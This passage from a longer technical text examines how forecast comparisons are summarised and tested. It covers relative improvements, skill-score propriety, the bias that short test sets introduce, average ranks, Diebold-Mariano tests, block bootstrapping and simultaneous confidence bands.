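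The same table can be used to compare how sensitive the summaries are to a failure at one gauge. If A keeps its 10% gains at the first four gauges while its loss at gauge 5 rises from the benchmark's 0.5, the mean improvement falls to zero when that loss reaches 0.70, the geometric figure at 0.76 and the pooled figure at 2.2. The median stays at 10% however large the loss becomes.

Researchers face the same choice when they combine quantile levels. The water demand study uses five levels, from 0.025 to 0.975. If the benchmark's forecasts are correct and the outcome is normal, the median forecast contributes 46% of the benchmark's total loss and each of the two outermost levels contributes 7%. Pooling the losses therefore gives a figure that mostly reflects the centre of the distribution, whereas averaging the five percentage improvements gives each level a weight of 20%. A method that improves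 only the tails will look much better when the percentages are averaged.

### When the ranking depends on the benchmark

Averaging loss ratios across series can favor whichever method is the benchmark. Suppose method X has losses of 1 and 2 on two series, and method Y has losses of 2 and 1, so neither is better overall. With Y as the benchmark, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so X looks 25% worse than Y. With X as the benchmark, Y has the same two ratios and looks 25% worse than X.

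The mean of the loss ratios is a weighted sum of the method's losses, with weights inversely proportional to the benchmark's losses. A series on which the benchmark happens to do very well therefore gets a very large weight, and other methods are unlikely to do well on exactly the same series. Changing the benchmark changes the weights and can change how the methods rank.

The geometric mean of X's ratios equals the geometric mean of X's losses divided by the geometric mean of the benchmark's losses. This divisor is the same for every method, so a different benchmark changes all the reported percentages but not the order of the methods. In the example, X's ratios have a geometric mean of √(0.5 × 2) = 1, so X and Y tie with either one as the benchmark. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommends the geometric mean for this kind of problem in computing, where engineers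 divide each machine's results on a set of test programs by those of a reference machine. Critics in that field object that the geometric mean of running times is not proportional to the total time a user waits, which is the same as the finance director's objection.

The pooled improvement also ranks methods in the same order whatever the benchmark, because every method's total loss is divided by the same benchmark total. The order given by the median improvement can change with the benchmark. Suppose method X has losses of 2, 4 and 6 on three series, and method Y has losses of 5, 6 and 2. Against a benchmark with a loss of 10 on each series, the median improvement is 60% for X and 50% for Y. Against a benchmark with losses of 20, 10 and 20, it is 70% for X and 75% for Y.

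Readers can convert pooled and geometric-mean improvements from one benchmark to another if the series and test days are the same. If linear quantile regression has a pooled improvement of 30% over a constant forecast and a neural network has 40%, the network's improvement over linear quantile regression is 1 − 0.6/0.7, or about 14%. Converting the arithmetic mean or median of per-series improvements requires the losses on every series.

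Converting matters because a large percentage improvement may only show that the benchmark is weak. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that probability forecasts can be worse than always stating an event's long-run frequency but better than stating random probabilities. They suggest requiring forecasts to score better than the best unskilled forecast.

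*Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark of that kind to evaluate forecasts of house prices in Melbourne. The forecasts were Huber quantiles, a family that includes ordinary quantiles as a special case. The benchmark was the Huber quantile of the 2,653 test prices themselves, and no constant has a lower average loss on those houses. This makes it harder to beat than a constant taken from past sales, though nobody could have issued it in advance. But it ignores the size, age and location of the house, so a given improvement over it is a smaller achievement than the same improvement over a regression on those predictors.

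### Nobody can reach 100%

A relative improvement of 100% would require a forecast that equals the outcome every time, which Wheatcroft argues is usually unattainable. Even a perfect weather model starts from imperfect measurements, and small initial errors grow in a chaotic atmosphere, so the best possible forecast is still a distribution with a positive expected loss.

The largest possible relative improvement can be far below 100%. In the simulation described earlier, the climatological forecaster had an average CRPS of 0.78 and the ideal forecaster 0.56. With the climatological forecaster as the benchmark, the ideal forecaster's relative improvement is 28%, and no method could be expected to do better without seeing the outcomes in advance. The unfocused forecaster's 19% is about two thirds of that maximum.

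Wheatcroft prefers to divide the gain by the attainable gain, but calculating that requires the score of the ideal forecast, which is unknown for real data. Pohle and colleagues describe the same limit on improvement and add that it depends on how predictable the variable is. A 5% improvement at a gauge with erratic flows may therefore be harder to achieve than a 20% improvement at a gauge with regular ones, but the 20% counts as the greater success in all four summaries. Dividing by the benchmark's loss removes differences in scale between series but only some of the differences in predictability.

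Wheatcroft also asks what the percentage means. If the mean absolute error falls from 4 to 3, the average distance between forecast and outcome falls by 25%, which is easy to understand. If the mean squared error falls from 4 to 3, the improvement is also 25%, but the root mean squared error, which is in the units of the data, falls by only 13%. This problem is smaller for the pinball loss and the CRPS because they are in the units of the data. For the shop that loses money in proportion to its pinball loss, a 25% improvement means losing a quarter less money. Wheatcroft warns that percentages based on different scores are still not comparable.

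He recommends reporting the plain difference between the two scores, which has a natural unit and no bias. This is good advice for one series, but across gauges that differ in size by a factor of 1,600, it brings back the problem of scale that relative improvement was meant to solve.

### Short test sets make the mean too low

Two equally good forecasters should have a relative improvement of zero over each other. On average they don't, and Wheatcroft proves this in a simple case. Each forecaster's forecast is the outcome plus independent noise from a standard normal distribution, so their expected squared errors are identical. Over N test points, the ratio of their mean squared errors follows an F distribution with N and N degrees of freedom, whose mean is N/(N − 2). The expected relative improvement is therefore

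1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2).

| Test points | Expected relative improvement of an equally good method |
|---|---|
| 10 | −25% |
| 20 | −11% |
| 50 | −4.2% |
| 100 | −2.0% |
| 730 | −0.3% |

The cause is the same asymmetry as in the example with losses (1, 2) and (2, 1). The ratio doubles when the benchmark's loss is, by chance, half its usual value, but only halves when that loss is double its usual value. These two effects don't cancel in the average, even though they are equally likely.

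Averaging over more series does not reduce this bias. With 20 test points per series, the mean improvement over ten thousand series will be very close to −11%, and the large number of series will make the figure look reliable. A method whose expected squared error was 5% lower than the benchmark's would show a mean improvement of about −5.6%, and a researcher might discard it. The bias has less effect on the ranking of two methods measured against the same benchmark, because in this example chance variation in the benchmark's error inflates both expected ratios by the same factor.

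The other three summaries avoid the problem in Wheatcroft's example, although he doesn't discuss them. Because the two forecasters are interchangeable, the ratio has the same distribution as its reciprocal. It is therefore as likely to be above 1 as below, so the median improvement is zero. Its logarithm is symmetric around zero, so the geometric figure also converges to zero. The pooled figure treats all the test points as one long test set. With 100 series of equal scale and 20 points each, its bias is −2/1998, or −0.1%.

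Wheatcroft's forecasters make independent errors, but the errors of real forecasters are correlated. When a neural network forecasts a flood badly, linear quantile regression usually does too, so both losses rise together and their ratio varies less. For two equally good methods with equally variable losses, the usual approximation for the mean of a ratio gives a bias of about −(1 − ρ) × c²/N, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' daily losses, c is the standard deviation of a daily loss divided by its mean, and N is the number of test days. For squared normal errors, c² is 2, which agrees with Wheatcroft's formula when N is large. For the pinball loss of a correct normal forecast, c² is about 0.9 at level 0.9 and 1.7 at level 0.975. With 20 test days at level 0.975, the bias is about −4% if the correlation is 0.5 and within 1% of zero if it is 0.9.

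The bias should therefore be negligible in studies with two years of daily test data, such as the one in Patras, but could matter for series with a dozen monthly or yearly outcomes. It is also largest for algorithms that work very differently from the benchmark, because their losses are the least correlated with the benchmark's losses.

The bias also arises with scores other than squared error. In a second experiment, Wheatcroft had two forecasters state random probabilities for a yes-or-no event and let the true probability equal one or the other with equal chance, so that neither forecaster was better. He repeated this for test sets of different sizes. The skill scores were biased for both the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, and the logarithmic score, while the plain differences in score showed no bias. He adds that a significance test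 based on the skill score would find the benchmark superior too often.

### Are skill scores proper?

Gneiting and Raftery call skill scores generally improper. Pohle and colleagues state that skill scores rank methods exactly as the underlying scores do, and so give forecasters the right incentive. These statements don't conflict, because they are about different quantities.

Suppose the flow at a gauge is 8 on 60% of days and 12 on the other 40%, independently from day to day, so the median is 8. At level 0.5, the pinball loss is half the distance between the forecast and the actual flow. A benchmark that always forecasts 11 has a loss of 1.5 when the flow is 8 and 0.5 when it is 12, or 1.1 on average. An honest forecaster forecasts 8 and has an average loss of 0.8. A forecaster who hedges, meaning one who reports something other than their true belief, forecasts 12 and has an average loss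 of 1.2.

With a single test day, the honest forecaster's ratio is 0 if the flow is 8 and 2/0.5 = 4 if it is 12. The expected ratio is 1.6, an expected relative improvement of −60%. The hedger's ratio is 2/1.5 = 1.33 if the flow is 8 and 0 if it is 12, which gives an expected ratio of 0.8 and an improvement of +20%. Hedging pays because the benchmark is nearly right on days at 12, so dividing by its small loss makes a miss on those days very expensive. A longer test set weakens the effect:

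| Test days | Expected improvement, honest forecast of 8 | Expected improvement, hedged forecast of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60% | +20% |
| 2 | −12% | +4% |
| 3 | +4% | −1% |
| 20 | +24% | −8% |
| No limit | +27% | −9% |

Gneiting and Raftery's warning applies to the rows with a finite number of test days, where a forecaster who wants the best expected skill score may do better by misreporting. Pohle and colleagues define the skill score as one minus the ratio of the two expected losses, which for the honest forecaster is 1 − 0.8/1.1, as in the bottom row. The benchmark's expected loss is a fixed positive number, so dividing by it can't change how forecasters rank. Pohle and colleagues also show that the skill score calculated from a sample approaches this value as the test set grows, if the average scores obey a central limit theorem, and they use this result to construct confidence bands.

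Jolliffe and Stephenson explained when the Brier skill score is proper. If the benchmark is the long-run frequency of the event, and the forecaster estimates it from other data, the benchmark's long-run score is a constant and the skill score is proper. If the frequency comes from the outcomes being forecast, the numerator and denominator depend on the same data, and the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. Jolliffe and Stephenson, like Gneiting and Raftery, reject S. J. Mason's 2004 claim that the skill score is also proper in this second case.

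The test loss of linear quantile regression depends on the outcomes that the other algorithms also forecast, so dividing by it can make the score improper. The mean scaled score instead divides each series' loss by a measure of that series' scale in the training period, such as the average change from one day to the next, and then averages over the series. This keeps the score proper, but the result is no longer a percentage improvement over a benchmark.

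Adding series corrects the ranking of forecasters under some summaries but not others. If a researcher scored the honest forecaster and the hedger at a thousand such gauges with one test day each, the mean relative improvement would be near −60% for the honest forecaster and +20% for the hedger. The pooled figures for the same thousand days would be near +27% and −9%, respectively. With the geometric figure, the benchmark does not affect the incentive, because its logarithm is a separate term. The logarithm of the method's own loss still does, however, and on a very short test set it rewards forecasts that are occasionally exact, because a loss close to zero pulls the geometric mean down sharply.

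With long test sets, all four summaries favour the true quantiles, because these have the lowest expected loss on every series. Tyralis and colleagues rely on this when they note that consistency carries over to skill scores, at least for large test samples. This result doesn't help in choosing between methods A and B, because neither issues the true quantiles.

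## Simulations in which the mean, the median and the average rank choose different models

With long test sets, all the usual summaries favour the true quantiles, which leaves open how long a test set has to be. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, using a simulation in which every outcome came from a standard normal distribution. The true model forecast exactly that distribution, and a narrow model forecast a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.85. The narrow model's upper quantiles are too low. Its 0.9 quantile is 1.09 instead of 1.28, so 14% of outcomes exceed it, and its 0.99 quantile is 1.98 instead of 2.33, so 2.4% exceed it.

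Corani and colleagues drew 100,000 test sets for each of three lengths (4, 28 and 100 outcomes), with each test set representing one series. They averaged each model's losses within every test set and compared the models by the mean of these averages and by the average rank. The model with the lower loss on a test set gets rank 1 and the other gets rank 2, so an average rank above 1.5 means that a model had the higher loss on most test sets. The pinball losses in the table are doubled, as in the paper.

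| Score | Mean score, true model | Mean score, narrow model | True model's average rank, 4 outcomes | 28 outcomes | 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Pinball loss, level 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Pinball loss, level 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.91 | 1.58 | 1.37 |

Each model's mean scores were the same to two decimals at all three lengths, and the mean always favoured the true model. The average rank favoured the narrow model at level 0.9 with 4 outcomes, and at level 0.99 with both 4 and 28. Before rounding, the narrow model's expected score is 0.6% worse on the CRPS, 2% worse at level 0.9 and 8% worse at level 0.99. The average rank therefore chose the wrong model most often at level 0.99, where the narrow model's expected score was furthest behind.

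### Many small gains and a few large losses

At level 0.99 the narrow model's forecast is 0.349 lower than the true one. When the outcome falls below both forecasts, the narrow model's doubled loss is smaller by 2 × 0.01 × 0.349, or 0.007. When the outcome lands above both, its loss is larger by 2 × 0.99 × 0.349, or 0.691, which is 99 times as much. (The paper prints this factor as (1 − p)/p, where p is the level. It should be p/(1 − p), which gives the values the paper lists: 4 at level 0.8, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.)

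If no outcome in a test set exceeds the narrow model's forecast, the narrow model has the lower loss. The chance of this is 0.976 for one outcome and 0.976⁴, or 91%, for four, which explains the true model's average rank of 1.91. At level 0.9 the chance for four outcomes is 0.862⁴, or 55%. The narrow model also had the lower loss in another 4% of test sets at that level, in which an outcome exceeded its forecast by so little that the small gains on the other three outweighed the extra loss.

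Over 1,000 outcomes at level 0.99, the narrow model's total quantile loss is about 6.8 lower than its competitor's on the 976 outcomes that stay below its forecast and about 11.1 higher on the remaining 24. If each test set has four outcomes, those 24 fall in about 9% of the sets. The mean counts these larger losses in full, while the average rank counts each of those sets as one defeat, with the same weight as a win by a few thousandths.

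Skewness measures this lopsidedness as the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution, and Corani and colleagues call values above 1 strong and above 5 extreme. They scored the true model on 100,000 single outcomes and found a skewness of 1.9 for the CRPS. For the pinball loss it was 1.0 at the median, 4.1 at level 0.9, 6.9 at 0.95 and 18.3 at 0.99. Interval scores were more skewed than the pinball loss at the same nominal level. For example, the skewness was 5.5 for a 90% interval, because its ends are the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles.

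Averaging n independent losses divides the skewness by √n. That is too slow to help much at high levels:

| Score | One outcome | Average of 4 | Average of 28 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pinball loss, level 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Pinball loss, level 0.99 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

Adding more series does not reduce this skewness, because each series still has a short test set. The average rank over the 100,000 test sets was therefore very precise but still wrong.

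### The median and the geometric mean

In an appendix, Corani and colleagues report two more summaries of the same simulation. One is the median of the 100,000 average losses. The other, which they call the relative score, is the geometric mean of the ratios of the narrow model's loss to the true model's, so a value below 1 favours the narrow model. The model that each summary chooses is as follows:

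| Score | Outcomes per test set | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of ratios | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 4 | true | true | narrow | true |
| CRPS | 28 or 100 | true | true | true | true |
| Pinball loss, level 0.9 | 4 | true | narrow | narrow | narrow |
| Pinball loss, level 0.9 | 28 or 100 | true | true | true | true |
| Pinball loss, level 0.99 | 4 | true | narrow | narrow | narrow |
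| Pinball loss, level 0.99 | 28 | true | narrow | true | narrow |
| Pinball loss, level 0.99 | 100 | true | true | true | true |

The median fails for the same reason as the average rank. At level 0.99 with four outcomes, the median test set almost certainly has no large loss, and the narrow model looks better on such sets (a median of 0.042 against 0.047).

The geometric mean uses the size of every loss, but the logarithm compresses the large ones. When none of the four outcomes in a set exceeds the forecast, the narrow model's loss at level 0.99 is typically about 15% lower than the true model's. The few sets with exceedances do not fully offset this, and the relative score is 0.934. A researcher who used the true model as the benchmark would therefore report a 6.6% improvement for the narrow model, although its expected loss is 8% higher. Pohle and colleagues' guarantee that skill scores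 rank methods in the same order as the underlying scores applies to expected scores, which an average of four outcomes approximates badly.

The geometric mean is also the only summary that chose the narrow model on the CRPS, with a ratio of 0.995 at length 4. The appendix omits this exception and states that the true distribution has the better CRPS at every length. The margin is tiny, but it shows that scoring the whole distribution does not always prevent a summary from choosing the narrow model. At level 0.99, however, the geometric mean began choosing the true distribution at a shorter length than the median and the average rank did.

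### How long a test set has to be

At level 0.99, the chance that a test set contains no outcome above the narrow forecast falls from 91% at 4 outcomes to 51% at 28 and 9% at 100. When the calculation is extended to other lengths, the true model starts to have the better average rank at 6 outcomes for level 0.9 and at about 40 for level 0.99. These thresholds hold only for this pair of models. Corani and colleagues say it is hard to determine in general when a test set is long enough, because that depends on the score and on the unknown distribution of the outcomes.

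With test sets of length 100, the two models can tie at level 0.99. If one outcome lands above both forecasts and the other 99 fall below both, the 99 small gains exactly cancel the one large loss. This happens in about 9% of test sets. Corani and colleagues state that there were no ties, so rounding errors presumably broke these ties, and the average ranks of 1.37 and 1.63 are a little less exact than they look.

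Counting exceedances is a more general way to judge length. Coelho (2026) proves in *Comparing tail forecasts* that the difference between two forecasters' pinball losses on a given day can be calculated in advance unless the outcome falls beyond at least one of the forecasts, so the exceedances are the real sample size. A calibrated forecast at the 2.5% level has about six in a year of 250 trading days. In Coelho's simulations with normal outcomes, a procedure for telling the correct interval from one that was too narrow needed a median of 191 to 237 outcomes outside the narrow interval, whether the stated coverage was 80% or 99.5%. The total number of outcomes needed was inversely proportional to the share that the intervals were meant to miss.

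Coelho also shows that a shortage of exceedances favours the narrower of two forecasts, whichever is better. If Corani and colleagues had compared the true model with one that was too wide, the true model would have won at least 96% of the test sets of four at level 0.99, but only because its forecast was lower. With short test sets, winning on average rank is therefore very weak evidence for a method whose upper quantiles are lower than its rivals'. It is stronger evidence if they are higher, because the bias then works against the method.

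Luck also affects scores on short test sets, and it need not favour either forecaster. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) considers two forecasters of yes-or-no events whose true probability is one half. One knows this and the other is 10 percentage points off. Under the Brier score, the worse forecaster comes out ahead 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. The better forecaster wins most contests at both lengths, so it would have the better average rank over many contests. With the pinball loss at level 0.99 and 28 outcomes, however, the worse forecaster has the better average rank over many contests.

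### Ranks depend on the other competitors

Some benchmarks report a win rate instead of an average rank. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, define it as the chance that a method has a lower error than another method picked at random, on a task picked at random, with a tie counting as half a win. Corani and colleagues describe it as the share of series on which a method comes first, and say that it matches the average rank only when there are two methods. Under the definition in *fev-bench* the match is exact for any number of methods M:

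win rate = (M − average rank) ÷ (M − 1).

A win rate of this kind therefore has the same weakness on short test sets. The tasks in *fev-bench* are less vulnerable to it than the simulated test sets, because each task's error is an average over all its series and up to 20 test windows, and the highest quantile level scored is 0.9. Shchur and colleagues note as limitations that the win rate ignores the size of the differences and changes when new methods join the benchmark.

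The other algorithms in a comparison can determine which of two methods has the better average rank. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, construct an example with 20 data sets. Algorithm A has an accuracy of 50 on the first ten and 80 on the other ten, and algorithm B has the reverse, so the two tie when compared on their own. Three more algorithms are then added. All three score between A and B on the first ten data sets, while on the other ten, two score above both and one scores below both. The average ranks, where 1 is best, become 4 for A and 2.5 for B, although the accuracies of A and B have not changed.

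The choice of methods in a comparison can distort average ranks even without bad intent. Suppose a team compares its new method with an existing one and includes three weaker variants of its own method. On half the series, the new method is best and the variants also beat the existing method, which ranks fifth. On the other half, the existing method ranks first and the new method second. The new method's average rank is then 1.5 and the existing method's is 3, although each beats the other on half the series. A method's mean scaled score does not depend on which other methods are included, as long as the scale comes from the series' own past. Ranks calculated for only the two methods of interest are also unaffected by the variants.

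Ranks can also reward a forecaster for misreporting, because a rank is a nonlinear function of the score, and a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper. MacKay notes that near the end of a tournament with a single prize, players just behind the leader have a reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Similarly, at level 0.99 with four outcomes per test set, a forecaster who knows the true quantile but reports a slightly lower number would beat an honest rival in 96% of test sets.

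### How far to trust the mean

Corani and colleagues conclude that when the criteria conflict, researchers should generally trust the mean scaled score. The simulation supports this when the goal is to find the model with the lower expected score. However, the mean did so well partly because it was taken over 100,000 test sets. At level 0.99, a study of 54 independent series (the number of gauges in Patras) with four outcomes each would give the narrow model the lower mean loss almost a quarter of the time. With 250 series, this would happen about 4% of the time. Real series are rarely independent, since one hot week raises water demand in every district, so a real study would need more of them.

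Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, tested the mean loss on single series, where there are no other series to average over. The study simulated 50,000 samples of daily returns from a distribution with heavy tails and compared the correct model with one that assumed a normal distribution. For a million-dollar portfolio, the correct 1% quantile is a loss of $26,147, and the normal model's is $22,995. With 251 returns, the normal model was significantly better on the usual test of the mean loss difference in 3.8% of samples, and the correct model was significantly better in 0.9%. With 2,500 returns, the figures were 0.3% and 15.2%. When the volatility of the returns also changed over time, the test with 251 returns favored the wrong model in 10.1% of samples and the correct one in 0.5%. Bauer's explanation, like that of Corani and colleagues, is that the normal model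 scores better on every day without a large loss.

The model with the lower expected score may not be the one a user wants. In the simulation every series has the same distribution, so the narrow model is not really better on any of them and wins only by chance. On real series, a method can be really better at most sites and worse at a few, like method A in the example of the five gauges. The mean and the average rank then disagree however long the test sets are. Corani and colleagues state in their abstract that all the criteria converge to the same choice as test sets grow, which is true of their simulation, where one model is correct for every series, but not in general.

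When the mean and the average rank favour different models, a researcher can look for the cause by recalculating the ranks on the first quarter of the test period, then the first half, then all of it. If a method's average rank worsens steadily as outcomes are added, as one model's did when Corani and colleagues lengthened the test period for sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, the short tests probably made it look better than it is. If the rank stays about the same, the methods more likely suit different series, and the choice depends on whether the user cares about the total loss or the typical site.

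The mean has another weakness, which could not appear in the simulation because all the series had the same scale and their errors needed no scaling. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored point forecasts for 47 hourly electricity series from Denmark, dividing each error by the series' typical past change. One series recorded hydroelectric generation in an area with no hydroelectric plants, so it barely moved and its scale was almost zero. That series alone raised the mean scaled error of two neural networks to around a million, although their performance on the group as a whole was unremarkable. The conclusion from the average ranks was the same with and without it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi present this series as a further argument for ranks, which they had chosen as their primary comparison because readers of a table of means are tempted to rank methods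 by the third decimal place.

Their case is strong evidence against publishing a mean without looking at the individual series. It is weaker evidence for ranks, because the problem came from dividing by a scale near zero, and they solved it by excluding any series with fewer than three distinct values in its past. A scale that is ten times too small would be harder to notice than one that pushes the mean to a million, but publishing the mean with and without the most influential series would help to expose it. Corani and colleagues recommend calculating the mean with at least two different scales, although in their sales data the choice of scale never changed the winner.

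*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending the median or the geometric mean when there are outliers. The better choice depends on what caused the extreme loss. If a sensor failed or a scale was close to zero, the loss isn't evidence about the method, and it should have little effect on the summary, as is the case with the median. If the flow exceeded the 0.99 quantile, the large loss is most of the evidence the test set contains about that forecast, and a good 0.99 quantile can't be distinguished from a bad one using a summary that ignores it. It is therefore safer to remove faulty series by a rule fixed before the scores are known, and to keep the large losses that remain.

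## How to tell an improvement from chance

A method's lead may be luck even when every summary favours it. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) compares two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professionals and one from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. The survey forecasts had the lower mean squared error, 1.80 against 1.92, but one of the two would come out ahead in any sample, even if they were equally good in the long run. Researchers use statistical tests and confidence intervals to judge how large a lead luck alone could produce.

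### What a test set samples

The margin of error depends on whether the result is meant to apply only to later days or also to other gauges. If the utility in Patras wants to know whether a method will keep its lead at the same 54 gauges in later years, the test days are the sample and the gauges are fixed. If another city wants to know whether the lead would hold on its own network, the gauges are a sample too, and a narrow one, since they all come from one city. More test days do little to reduce the uncertainty about new gauges.

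Neighbouring days are not independent. A heatwave can last a week, and a model that underestimates demand on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday. If each day's score difference between two methods has a correlation of 0.6 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades geometrically, 730 days give roughly as much information about the average difference as 180 independent days.

Dependence between series is harder to overcome, because adding series doesn't remove it. If the score differences at any two gauges on the same day have a correlation of 0.3, then 54 gauges give only as much information as 3.2 independent ones, and a thousand gauges would give as much as 3.3. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, model each score difference as the sum of a lasting difference, a response to shocks common to all series, and a local remainder.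 Averaging over many series removes the remainder but not the common shocks. The researchers found strong dependence of this kind when they compared the OECD's and the IMF's growth forecasts for 29 countries between 1998 and 2016, a period that includes the global financial crisis. Their tests showed little difference in accuracy between the two institutions.

A simple remedy is to average the score differences over all gauges on each day and treat the 730 daily averages as a single series. Each average then includes whatever the gauges have in common that day, which leaves only the dependence between days to account for.

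### The Diebold-Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for such a series in 1995. To compare a neural network with linear quantile regression, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Subtract the network's pinball loss from the benchmark's on each test day.
2. Average the differences.
3. Estimate the standard error of that average, allowing for correlation between days.
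4. Divide the average by its standard error.
5. Reject equal accuracy if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

If the two methods were equally accurate in the long run, the ratio would fall outside these limits in about 5% of long test sets.

The third step needs the most care. If the days are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of days. If they are dependent, the researcher replaces the variance with the long-run variance, which adds twice the covariances between days one apart, two apart and so on, usually with weights that decline to zero. In the earlier example of a network that cuts the benchmark's loss from 0.40 to 0.36 litres per second, suppose the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 730 independent days, the test statistic is 2.16, which is significant. If the differences have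 a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next, the statistic falls to 1.59, and the 10% improvement is no longer significant. According to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), such positive correlation is typical of macroeconomic studies.

The test requires only that the score differences have a constant mean, a finite variance, and a correlation between two days that depends only on how far apart they are. It assumes nothing about how the forecasts were made, so it also works for expert judgement and secret algorithms. Diebold recommends checking these conditions by plotting the differences and looking for trends and breaks. He also complains that many researchers use the test to choose between models, a task for which he prefers methods that use the full sample. A significant result therefore applies to the forecasts actually issued, with the training data and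 settings used to produce them.

Consecutive forecasts made several days ahead are affected by the same unexpected events, so even ideal forecasts made k days ahead can have errors that are correlated up to k − 1 days apart. Diebold and Mariano therefore included only the covariances up to that distance in their variance estimate. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), an estimator that sets the number of covariances by the length of the test set tends to give larger variance estimates, and so fewer significant results. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the standard estimate is frequently negative for forecasts several steps ahead in small samples, which leaves the test statistic undefined. Giving more distant covariances less weight can prevent this.

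A common correction for small samples multiplies the statistic by

√[(N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N],

where N is the number of test points and h is the number of steps ahead. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a comparison of machine-learning inflation forecasts with a traditional economic model, applies it to samples of 204 to 208 observations. With samples that long it hardly matters one step ahead, where the factor is 0.998. With 20 observations and forecasts four steps ahead, it is 0.82, so a statistic of 2.2 shrinks to 1.8.

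Neither remedy helps if the dependence is very strong. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that as the correlation between neighbouring differences grows, the test first loses the ability to detect a better method and then, past a threshold, finds differences that do not exist. They warn that naive benchmarks are especially likely to cause this problem. In their comparison of a simple autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2%, the test found no significant difference, even at short horizons where the constant was less accurate. Inflation can stay above or below 2% for years, so the constant's errors persist. It may therefore be harder to show an advantage over a poor benchmark than over a good one. Linear quantile regression with recent outcomes among its predictors should cause less of this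 problem than a constant quantile, because its forecasts adjust when the level of the series shifts.

### Bootstrapping a relative improvement

The Diebold-Mariano test concerns the difference in average loss, in litres per second, while most papers report a percentage improvement. The block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in that percentage. The researcher cuts the test period into overlapping blocks of consecutive days, then draws blocks at random with replacement and joins them until they form a new test period of the original length. They then recalculate both methods' average losses and the relative improvement on the drawn days. After a thousand or more repetitions, the standard deviation of the recalculated improvements estimates the standard error of the original one.

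Drawing blocks of days keeps most of the dependence between days, whereas drawing single days would break up the heatwaves and make the margin too small. Drawing the same days for every method and gauge keeps the dependence between gauges. The margin accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of days, whereas some forecasting leaderboards resample whole tasks. It also does not correct the downward bias that Wheatcroft found in relative improvements on short test sets.

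Blocks that are too short lose dependence, while blocks that are too long leave too few to draw from. Pohle and colleagues recommend taking the fourth root of the number of test points, rounding it down, multiplying by three, and then checking other lengths. For 730 days this gives blocks of 15 days, so each artificial test period consists of 49 blocks, the last one cut short.

### Many comparisons at once

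The water demand study in Patras allows 1,620 comparisons with the benchmark, one for each rival method, gauge and level. If all the methods were equally good, testing each comparison at the 5% level would produce about 81 significant results by chance, about 40 of them in favour of the rival methods. A paper that reported only those 40 would seem to provide strong evidence for the rival methods.

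Confidence intervals have the same problem. A single 90% interval contains the true improvement 90% of the time, but ten independent intervals all contain their true values only 35% of the time. Correlation between the comparisons only partly solves this. Pohle and colleagues calculate that when the estimates of ten relative improvements have correlations of 0.6, all ten intervals contain the true values less than 60% of the time, even with unlimited data.

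A simultaneous confidence band is a set of intervals wide enough to contain all the true relative improvements at once with a stated probability. If a comparison's interval excludes zero, the researcher can call that difference significant, however many other comparisons the band covers.

The band needs assumptions much like those of the Diebold-Mariano test. Expected scores must be positive, and as the test period grows, the average scores of all methods, series and horizons must jointly approach a normal distribution whose variances and covariances can be estimated. The bootstrap must reproduce that distribution. The block bootstrap does so if the dependence between scores fades quickly enough over time and the scores have a finite moment of order slightly above two.

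The calculation starts with the block bootstrap described above, which gives a standard error for each relative improvement. Each interval then runs from the estimate minus c standard errors to the estimate plus c standard errors, with the same c throughout. For a single 90% interval, c is 1.645. Pohle and colleagues offer two ways of choosing a larger value:

- The Bonferroni band divides the permitted 10% error equally among the comparisons. This makes c 2.50 for 8 comparisons, 2.87 for 24 and 4.01 for 1,620.
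- The sup-t band takes c from the bootstrap. For each artificial test period, the researcher finds the comparison whose improvement moved furthest from its original estimate, measured in standard errors, and c is the value that this largest move stays below in 90% of the periods.

The bands widen slowly as the number of comparisons grows, and the Bonferroni band for 1,620 comparisons is only 2.4 times as wide as a single interval. The sup-t band can be narrower because it accounts for correlation between the comparisons. With unlimited data and correlations of 0.6, the Bonferroni band is more than 10% wider than necessary.

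The recommendation reverses for short test sets. Pohle and colleagues simulated scores for equally good methods, with normal errors and different degrees of dependence, and counted how often 90% bands contained all the true values. The table shows their results for 24 relative improvements when the errors of different methods had a correlation of 0.3.

| Correlation between neighbouring time points | Time points | Separate intervals, single days drawn | Separate intervals, blocks drawn | Sup-t band, blocks drawn | Bonferroni band, blocks drawn |
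|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 28% | 18% | 77% | 81% |
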